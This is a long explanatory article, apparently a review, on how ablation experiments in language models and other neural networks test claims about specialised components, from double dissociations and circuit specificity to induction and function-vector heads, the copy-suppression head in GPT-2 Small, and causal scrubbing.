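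They solve this by testing all four combinations of the two manipulations. The table shows the results expected if there are two separate processes, and the number of moves each condition would need under the one-process account if the simplest problem needs one move.

| Condition | Moves ahead | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | Low | Low |
| Ambiguous order | 2 | High | Low |
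| Deep search | 5 | Low | High |
| Both | 6 | High | High |

If the results match this table, a defender of the one-process account must claim that activity in the left region rises, falls and rises again as the number of moves increases. Chatham and Badre consider this so unlikely that the account becomes practically untenable. Their argument depends on the two demands being additive. If a problem with both features needed only four moves, activity in the left region would only have to rise and then fall, which is easier to believe.

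Ablations have the same weakness as the study of planning, which measured activity rather than damage. Suppose task 1 requires a model to find a name a few words back, and task 2 requires it to find a date many words back. If head A retrieves information over short distances and head B over long ones, ablating them produces a double dissociation, although neither head distinguishes names from dates. A researcher can check for this by testing names and dates at both distances. Ablating A will harm the retrieval of names at both distances if A is specialised for names, but the retrieval of nearby names and nearby dates if it is specialised for short distances.

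Testing many distances would be even better, since it would show the distance at which each head stops mattering. Chatham and Badre warn that three evenly spaced levels are not enough if the researcher only fits a straight line, because the middle level does not affect the slope.

### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani's six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of science questions from the ARC benchmark. Their five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3 4B.

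For each task, the researchers paired 1,000 prompts with corrupted versions that had different answers. Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects in two ways:

- Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the change in a component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the right answer's log-probability. It averages this gradient over five points between the prompts.
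- Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same kind of product, but changes how the gradient passes back through the network in order to approximate real patching better.

In the main analysis, a prompt's circuit was the 10% of components that scored highest on that prompt, and the task's circuit was every component in at least half of the prompts' circuits. Li and Subramani then set the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components (between 234 and 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (between about 229,000 and 350,000 per model).

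They measured a circuit's consistency by its reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task B's circuit. With six tasks, the specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B.$$

For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 50 points. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit harms accuracy on that task no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

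| Unit and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific. The 5.4-point gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Neuron reuse remained far below component reuse when Li and Subramani varied the size of the prompts' circuits from 1% to 30%.

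Differences in circuit size are unlikely to explain the average gaps. Removing a large circuit may widen the gap for its own task by doing more damage to every task, but this also narrows the gaps for the other five. The neuron averages may even be too low, because the easy and hard science questions count as separate tasks even though their circuits overlap.

### Why the larger components were not specific

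Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. With EAP-IG, the average circuit for a prompt contained between 20 and 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in the Gemma models, depending on the task. For addition, it contained all 28 MLP blocks in both Llama models. Removing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin most tasks, which would help explain why removing one task's circuit did about as much damage as removing another's.

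The random control is also weaker when a circuit contains most of a model's MLP blocks, because too few remain outside it to build a control with the same mix of components. Some of the 0.56 necessity may therefore reflect the difference between ablating MLP blocks and ablating heads. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it does not use the control.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the components that two circuits did not share had task-specific effects. They kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every prompt, then separately ablated the shared part of each pair of circuits and the parts exclusive to one task. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared part did the most damage, and ablating a task's exclusive components harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the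 accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. So even large components can be fairly specific to a task, although this was rare.

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks also depended more on the method that found them than on the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

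This matters for studies that treat shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a finding by Merullo and colleagues that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. The model may solve both tasks in the same way, but circuits also overlap for tasks as different as addition and science questions, so the shared components may be ones that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, which suggests a general role.

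Finding a component that every task needs does not necessarily mean the method is flawed. Li and Subramani suggest that reusing the same operations may help models to generalise, in which case the shared components would be worth studying for their own sake. But the results give reason to doubt that deleting whole heads or MLP blocks can remove only one ability from a model. It is unclear whether this also applies to models with more than 4 billion parameters or to tasks with several steps.

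### When a consistent circuit misses the mechanism

IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit didn't change the model's accuracy on the task. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. They ablated the 256 features that appeared in the circuits of at least half the IOI prompts, and the model still answered every question correctly. But when they ablated each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable.

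They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name vary from prompt to prompt. Requiring a circuit to be the same on every prompt can therefore exclude the components that do the task. The first ablation does not show that the model has no features specialised for IOI.

Otherwise, the feature circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks. They were also slightly more consistent than the neuron circuits and about a tenth of the size. Smaller units gave more specific circuits in this model, but those circuits were less consistent than the ones made of heads and MLP blocks.

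### Subspaces that dissociate when neurons do not

The part of a network that is specialised for a task may not be a set of neurons at all. Suppose task 1 needs a quantity $a$ and task 2 needs an unrelated quantity $b$, and two neurons have the activations

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b.$$

Setting either neuron's activation, $n_1$ or $n_2$, to zero disrupts both $a$ and $b$. But $(n_1 + n_2)/2$ equals $a$ and $(n_1 - n_2)/2$ equals $b$, so a researcher can remove $a$ and leave $b$ intact by setting the first combination to zero and then recalculating both activations. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a set of such directions defines a subspace.

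In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (October 2026), Saha, Bergen and Khosla applied this idea to recurrent networks, which process an input one time step at a time. They trained a linear map $Q$ that converts the activations $h$ into new coordinates $z = Qh$, so that one group of coordinates was sufficient for task 1 and another for task 2. They then set one group to zero at every time step, converted the result back with $Q^{-1}$, and measured accuracy on both tasks.

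They measured the strength of a double dissociation with an index,

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),\; 0\big),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the drops on the tasks that they should spare. In the table at the start of this section, the targeted drops are 40 and 35 points and the others are 2 and 3 points, so the index is $0.35 - 0.03 = 0.32$. A single dissociation scores zero.

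Saha and colleagues trained networks with 256 units on 11 tasks and compared two of them. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. The results depended on the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input.

| What the researchers ablated | DDI with softplus activation | DDI with tanh activation |
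|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the coordinates | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even searching for the best grouping of single units raised the index only to 0.08. A researcher who ablated only units would have concluded that these networks have no parts specialised for the two tasks, but the subspace results contradict that conclusion.

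A flexible enough map could separate any two tasks, so Saha and colleagues tested for this on another set of ten networks, each of which had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The trained maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, to separate tasks that share most of their computation. The index never exceeded 0.052 for a comparison task and the same task with an added delay.

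These controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artefact of the method. They work like a matched random ablation, but they match the flexibility of the search instead of the number of components. The result also depends on the size of the subspace. In the motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A clear dissociation required ablating a subspace of about 15 dimensions.

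The evidence for language models is weaker because Saha and colleagues did not ablate their subspaces and measure what the models could still do. They trained one subspace to represent a sentence's grammar and another its meaning, then checked which sentences were closest together in each. In one model, the grammar subspace's advantage over the meaning subspace at finding sentences with matching grammar was 0.94 with a general linear map (0 means no advantage), but 0.33 when each subspace had to consist of whole units. This shows that the model represents grammar and meaning in partly separate directions, but it may not use those directions separately.

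These results are compatible with Li and Subramani's. An MLP block that is necessary for every task may write information for different tasks to different subspaces, so the block is not specialised even though parts of its output are. Whether researchers find specialised parts therefore depends on which units they ablate, and a failure to find a dissociation between heads or neurons is evidence only about those units.

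### Comparisons with the brain

Two studies from 2026 compare damaged language models with brain data. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They gave the text to six multilingual models and trained a regression to predict each person's brain activity from the models' final-layer activations.

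They then identified weights that mattered for all three languages and weights that mattered mainly for one. Setting 1% of the weights to zero in the shared group reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. Ablating the weights for a single language reduced the correlation less, and in the model they show in detail, the reduction was largest for native speakers of that language. Ablating the English weights also reduced it more for French speakers than for Chinese speakers, and ablating the French weights reduced it more for English speakers than for Chinese speakers.

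The second result resembles a double dissociation with three languages instead of two tasks. It is good evidence that some weights matter more for one language than for others, but weaker evidence about the brain. The French speakers heard a French text, so ablating weights that are important for French would make the model's activations a worse summary of that text. Predictions of the speakers' brain activity could then get worse even if their brains processed French the same way as any other language.

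The effect of ablating the shared weights is hard to interpret for a different reason. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, a level at which a model can barely process language. Cui and colleagues included a random ablation as a control but acknowledge that it does not fully rule out general damage as the cause. They recommend varying the number of weights removed and comparing ablations that make the model equally bad at predicting text. Matching ablations by their effect on prediction would be stricter than matching them by number of weights, since removing a random 1% of weights may do much less harm than removing the most important 1%.

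Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared a model's errors with those of people who had lost some language ability after a stroke. They trained regressions that used the types of error a patient made to predict where the patient's brain was damaged, with data from 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They then added random noise to the weights of a model with 13 billion parameters, one layer at a time, and gave it the same tests.

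The regression converted the errors of each damaged version of the model into a predicted brain lesion. The researchers compared this prediction with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's. The prediction matched these patients' lesions better than those of randomly chosen patients for 67% of the versions in picture naming and 68.3% in sentence completion. The regression predicted damage along one language pathway in the brain from errors of meaning, such as "goat" for "sheep", and along another from errors of sound, such as "sheeb".

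This looks like a double dissociation, but Fridriksson and colleagues accept that it may come from the patients' data, on which they trained the regressions. The match with real lesions may have the same source, because the regression predicts the lesion that patients with certain errors tend to have, and the comparison group consists of patients with similar errors. A made-up list of errors would probably also pass the test if it resembled a real patient's. The study therefore shows that a damaged model can make a human-like mixture of errors, but not that its layers are specialised in the way brain regions are. Two of the researchers own stakes in companies with patents on the method.

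Evidence about which layers produced which errors is more relevant to specialisation. Errors of meaning were most common when the researchers disrupted the middle layers, roughly 8 to 20, while the first five layers were more resistant to damage. Fridriksson and colleagues propose starting from the patients instead and finding which layers must be damaged to reproduce each patient's errors. If patients with errors of meaning consistently matched damage to one group of layers, and patients with errors of sound matched damage to another, the model would show a double dissociation. This may be difficult to find, because the damaged model made far fewer errors of sound than the patients did. The difference is probably because the model produces text from tokens and never has to assemble a word from its sounds.

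## How do targeted ablations separate rival accounts?

Zeroing $m$ in the toy network did the same damage in all four wirings, so the researcher needed experiments whose results would depend on the wiring. An ablation designed this way is a targeted ablation. Researchers have used targeted ablations in real language models to investigate which attention heads let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, and why one head in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of the right answer.

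### Two explanations of in-context learning

A language model can continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", although the prompt contains no instructions. Learning from the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as its source.

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's logit. The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. In a passage that has already mentioned the Dursleys, an induction head helps the model finish the name after "Durs".

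A function-vector head carries information about the task, for example that the answer should be the opposite of the last word. Researchers add up the average outputs of several such heads to get a function vector. If they add the vector for antonyms to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model can produce antonyms.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored every head in 12 language models for both behaviours. For the induction score, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. The score, from 0 to 1, is the average share of a head's attention during the second half that falls on the token an induction head should copy.

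For the function-vector score, they gave the model ten examples of a task but shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with $\bar{h}$, its average output on intact prompts for that task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ h = \bar{h}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

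This is a form of denoising, so it measures what a head's output can cause. The induction score only describes where a head attends.

### Early evidence for induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. If $L(t)$ is the average loss at position $t$, their measure is the difference between $L(50)$ and $L(500)$. Yin and Steinhardt call $L(50) - L(500)$ the token-loss difference, and a larger value means that the model gains more from the extra context. (Olsson and colleagues subtracted the other way round.)

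In every model with more than one layer, this token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, just as induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues ran ablations only on small models, with up to six layers. They set one head's output to zero but kept the attention weights of all later heads as they were in the intact run. In models without MLP blocks, almost all of the difference seemed to come from induction heads. But because the later attention weights were fixed, this method cannot detect a head's influence on where later heads attend, so it misses how earlier heads help induction heads find the right token.

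Ablating most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, which made the damaged model seem better at learning from context. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the context. An ablation that damages the general knowledge would then hurt predictions less at position 500 than at position 50, because there is more context to partly make up for the damage.

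The arithmetic is simple. If an ablation raises the loss at position $t$ by $h(t)$, the token-loss difference changes by

$$h(50) - h(500).$$

Suppose the loss rises by 0.3 at position 50 but by only 0.1 at position 500. The token-loss difference then rises by 0.2, even though the model has become worse at both positions.

Olsson and colleagues were cautious about larger models. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and pointed out that other mechanisms might form at the same time as induction heads. They also distinguished their measure of in-context learning from what most people mean by the term, which is few-shot learning, the ability to do a specific task after seeing a few examples.

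### Sparing the function-vector heads

Later studies measured few-shot accuracy directly and found that ablating induction heads reduced it. This result fits two accounts. Induction heads may do few-shot tasks by matching and copying. Alternatively, some heads with high induction scores may also carry function vectors, in which case accuracy falls because the function vectors are lost.

Yin and Steinhardt found the second account plausible. In seven of their 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads. A researcher who ablates the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore probably remove many of the function-vector heads too.

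To separate the accounts, they used ablation with exclusion. When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next head on the list instead. When they ablated function-vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. The two accounts predict different results for these experiments:

| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy if induction heads drive it | Few-shot accuracy if function-vector heads drive it |
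|---|---|---|
| Top induction heads | Large drop | Large drop, if they include enough function-vector heads |
| Top induction heads, sparing function-vector heads | Large drop | About the same drop as for random heads |
| Top function-vector heads, sparing induction heads | About the same drop as for random heads | Large drop |

Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation on between 1% and 20% of the heads in models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The two ablations had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

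These results are strong evidence that larger models can do few-shot tasks without most of their specialised induction heads. They are weaker evidence that copying is unimportant, because the experiment excludes whole heads from ablation. If an excluded head both carries a function vector and copies tokens, both functions stay intact.

The comparison also gives function-vector heads an advantage, since their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using different tasks for scoring and testing, but the tasks were still of the same general kind. The advantage could exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of head, but it does not explain why ablating the remaining induction heads did no more harm than ablating random heads.

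### Why token-loss difference gives the opposite answer

Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with exclusion but measured the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads now mattered more than function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models got larger. They concluded that their findings differed from earlier work mainly because of the choice of metric.

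In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in three new models with about 3 billion parameters, and their measurements help explain it. They ablated 9% of the heads and recorded the rise in loss at each position in a text. Ablating function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level, whereas the increase from ablating induction heads kept growing as the text went on.

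For function-vector heads, $h(50)$ and $h(500)$ in the formula above are therefore similar and largely cancel. Ablating these heads makes the model worse throughout the text but barely changes the token-loss difference. For induction heads, $h(500)$ is larger than $h(50)$, so ablating them reduces the difference.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the metric by changing how a model is trained. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and removed most of the training reward for copying. That model was 66% less accurate than the other at continuing a repeated random sequence. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying, so the reduction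 in training data was not the cause.

During training, the token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse in the model trained without copying. When Şahin and colleagues measured it only at positions where copying could not give the right token, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. So the sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues linked to in-context learning in general seems mainly to reflect copying.

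### Which results depend on the task or the model

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, as in the capital-cities example. On average, the model trained without copying got 19.5% right and the ordinary model got 20.6%. In some of these tasks, such as sorting text into a few categories, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers removed those examples, the model trained without copying scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads also formed in this model, and they still mattered for the tasks.

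Induction heads matter much more when the answer is in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which models had to predict artificial token sequences. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

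*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) seems at first to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters and ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, or about one head per layer at this size. In the models trained only on ordinary text, average scores on a set of few-shot tasks fell by 14.6% to 22.6%. Ablating random heads changed the scores by between −4.2% and +17.0%.

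But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from their ablation, so both accounts predict this drop. Their models also had at most 1 billion parameters, and Yin and Steinhardt found the clearest separation above that size. Repeating the experiment with those heads excluded would show whether the two studies' results conflict.

The effect of ablating induction heads also depends on how a model acquires its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one that started shallow and grew by duplicating layers, and another that ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. But ablating a large share of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. The finding that ablating induction heads does little more damage than ablating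 random heads therefore does not hold for all transformers of this size.

### What the comparison of two head types leaves out

During training, many heads that end up as function-vector heads first have high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt observed that induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. They found no heads that changed in the other direction. They suggest two explanations:

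- Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which give up copying once they learn something more effective.
- Function-vector heads may combine copying with another mechanism, so that their induction scores fall only because they divide their attention among more tasks.

They favour the first explanation, because function-vector heads with low induction scores are still important. Ablating a trained model cannot show whether induction heads were necessary for function-vector heads to develop. The experiment by Şahin and colleagues suggests that strong induction heads are not necessary, but their model still had some weak ones, so the experiment does not rule out a smaller role for induction heads.

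In-context learning may also depend on other kinds of head. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every example gives the sum of two numbers plus one. The heads that supplied the extra "plus one" were separate from the function-vector heads. A comparison of only induction heads and function-vector heads would have missed them.

Not all heads that respond to the task help with it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four labelled examples. Wang calls the heads that supported the right label writers and those that opposed it cancellers. In the smallest model, on one set of rules, zeroing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and zeroing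 both groups together barely changed it. Ablating only the combined group would have suggested that none of these heads mattered.

Zeroing the cancellers also raised accuracy in that setting from 54.6% to 61.4%. The model was barely better than guessing before the ablation, so it is unclear how much cancellers matter when a model does a task well. One group of cancellers opposed the right answer on one set of rules but supported it when the model had to give antonyms. A head that appears to hurt performance on a narrow task may therefore have a different role elsewhere, as a well-studied head in GPT-2 Small illustrates.

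### A head that lowers the right answer

The head is 10.7, also written L10H7. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it lowers the logit of the correct name, so Wang and colleagues called it a negative name-mover head. On repeated random sequences, it does the reverse of an induction head and lowers the logit of the token that followed the current token the first time. Researchers call heads that do this anti-induction heads.

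McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed one explanation for both results. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, L10H7 lowers its logit. They describe three steps, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", copied from the text.
2. At "and", L10H7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
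3. L10H7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes other words, including the right one, "war", more probable.

In the IOI task, the right answer is a name that name-mover heads have copied from the prompt, and in a repeated sequence it is a token that induction heads have copied. Copy suppression therefore makes the model worse at both tasks, even if it helps in ordinary text, where a copied word is often wrong.

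The three accounts disagree once the prompts are more varied:

| Prompt | Negative name-mover | Anti-induction head | Copy suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Lowers "Mary" | Lowers "the", which followed the earlier "to" | Lowers "Mary" |
| A repeated sequence of random tokens | No effect | Lowers the next token | Lowers the next token |
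| "All's fair in love and" | No effect | No effect | Lowers "love" |

McDougall and colleagues first selected the 5% of predictions on ordinary web text where L10H7 affected the model's output most. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. In a sample of them, 80% met the criteria for all three steps of copy suppression.

They also examined the head's query-key weights, which determine where it attends, and its output-value weights, which determine what it writes. If L10H7 suppresses copying, attending to a token should lower that token's logit. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. When the query was the direction that represents a prediction of a token, the head attended most strongly to that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. These results show that L10H7 can suppress copying, but not how much of its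 effect on ordinary text comes from doing so.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues tested whether copy suppression is the main role of head L10H7 by ablating everything the head does except copy suppression. If it is, the model should behave almost as it did before. If the head mainly does something else, the damage should be close to that of ablating the whole head.

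The researchers restricted what each attended token contributes to the head's output in two ways:

- The query-key restriction keeps contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts as the next token at that point. It replaces all other contributions with their means.
- The output-value restriction keeps only the part of each contribution that lowers the logit of the token it came from. If the head attends to "love", for example, only the reduction in the logit for "love" remains.

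Let $D_{\text{CS}}$ be the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions after this ablation, and let $D_{\text{mean}}$ be the same quantity when the head's entire direct effect is mean-ablated. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression preserves is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

For example, if ablating the whole head produces a divergence of 0.10 and the restricted version produces 0.02, copy suppression preserves 80% of the effect.

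| What the researchers restricted | Share of the effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Which tokens the head can respond to (query-key) | 95.2% |
| What the head can write (output-value) | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

L10H7 has most of its direct effect by lowering the logits of tokens that the model was about to copy. The share of its effect that came from this rose to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where ablating the head made the most difference. Neither earlier account predicts this behavior on web text, because most web text is neither IOI sentences nor repeated random sequences.

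### What the remaining 23% means

The 23% measures average changes in the model's predictions, so it doesn't show that L10H7 performs another task 23% of the time. Some of what the ablation removed may still be copy suppression in a broader sense. For example, after attending to "prisons", the head may suppress "prison" more than "prisons". The output-value restriction removes the effect on "prison" because it keeps only the effect on the exact token. McDougall and colleagues looked at cases where the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of them, the most suppressed token was a related form of the same word or a piece of it.

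The share also depends on the metric. Copy suppression preserved 82% of the head's average effect on the model's loss, an average in which helpful and harmful changes offset each other. When the researchers counted the size of every change regardless of direction, it preserved only 45%. L10H7 often changes the loss slightly in ways that copy suppression does not explain.

L10H7's score should also be compared with the scores of other heads rather than with zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same kind of ablation to other heads in the last three layers, many also scored above 50%. L10H7 had the highest score, which supports their account, but a score of 50% would have been weak evidence of copy suppression.

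The 95.2% for the query-key restriction provides little evidence about what determines where the head attends, because the restriction limits which tokens can contribute but keeps the head's original attention weights on those tokens. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention using only the directions that represent predicted tokens. This preserved just 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised the share to 61%. The head's attention must therefore also depend on information that the researchers have not identified.

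Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the IOI task. When the researchers ablated the name-movers, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, had less to suppress, and these two heads accounted for 39% of the total change in the direct contributions of later heads. The backup heads also contributed, but unlike these two heads, they attend less to a name when the name-movers predict it. Removing the direction that represents the predicted name had little effect on most backup heads, so their response seems to depend on a different signal.

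### Choosing an experiment on which the accounts disagree

In both cases, the researchers made progress by finding an intervention for which the accounts predicted different results. As in the toy network, measuring the original result more precisely would not have settled either case.

To separate rival accounts, a researcher can write down what each one predicts before running an experiment, as in the tables above. The researcher can then check whether the expected difference is large enough to measure and whether the intervention affects anything else the accounts depend on.

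The same approach could help with the open question about function-vector heads. A researcher could take the heads that also have high induction scores and remove only the part of their output that raises the logits of the tokens they attend to. Accuracy on few-shot tasks should fall if these heads still rely on copying to do them, and barely change if they no longer do. Sparing or ablating whole heads cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it keeps or removes both functions together.

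## Why is this work laborious, and how much can be automated?

Running an ablation takes little compute. In GPT-2 Small, each ablation takes one pass through the model per prompt, and a program can test all 144 heads unattended. Most of the labour in a targeted ablation is deciding what to ablate, which prompts to use, and what to compare the result with.

### The steps of a targeted ablation

A researcher has to state the rival accounts precisely enough for each to predict a measurable result. The claim "Head 10.7 suppresses copying" doesn't specify how strongly the model must predict a token before the head responds, or whether attending to "prisons" but lowering the prediction of "prison" counts as suppression. McDougall and colleagues had to settle both points before they could ablate everything else the head does. The correct account may also not be among those tested. Stanford AI Lab's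 *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of matching algorithms to networks, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the network's actual causal structure.

The researcher then needs an intervention for which the accounts predict different results. For in-context learning, Yin and Steinhardt had to score every head in 12 models for two behaviours before they knew which heads to leave intact. Matched prompts take more work, and a set built for one task is seldom useful for another. Controls multiply the number of runs. The researcher needs several random sets of heads, because any one set may be unusually important or unimportant, and at least a second task to support a claim about specialisation.

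Ruling out interactions is the step that grows fastest. The numbers of single heads, pairs and triples in GPT-2 Small are

$$\binom{144}{1} = 144, \qquad \binom{144}{2} = 10{,}296, \qquad \binom{144}{3} = 487{,}344.$$

With 1,000 prompts per ablation, testing every triple of heads would take about 487 million runs of the model, and would still miss a behaviour that any one of four heads can sustain. Testing neurons would take far more runs, because GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, has 307,200 of them and therefore about 47 billion pairs. Searching for backups with conditional co-ablation takes less compute, but the researcher must already know the primary components.

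### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, automates one of these steps, deriving an experiment from a hypothesis. The method starts with a hypothesis about what each part of a network represents. It identifies which activations a researcher could swap between inputs without changing the network's behaviour if the hypothesis were true, then makes all of those swaps at once.

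Redwood's example is a small network that reads three numbers and answers true or false. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. A third activation, C, also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters.

This hypothesis allows two kinds of swap. The researcher can replace A with its value on any input where the first number falls on the same side of 3, and can do the equivalent for B and D. The researcher can also replace anything that supposedly does not matter, such as C, with its value on any input at all. One run of the test might go as follows:

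1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so D should represent "true".
2. Draw another input on which D should represent "true", such as (8, 0, 4). On this input A should be true and B false.
3. To compute A, draw an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and use the 4. Take the other numbers that A receives from a random input.
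4. To compute B, draw an input whose second number is at most 3, such as (7, 2, 6), and use the 2. Again take the other numbers from a random input.
5. Compute C on a random input.
6. Combine these values of A, B and C, run the rest of the network, and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

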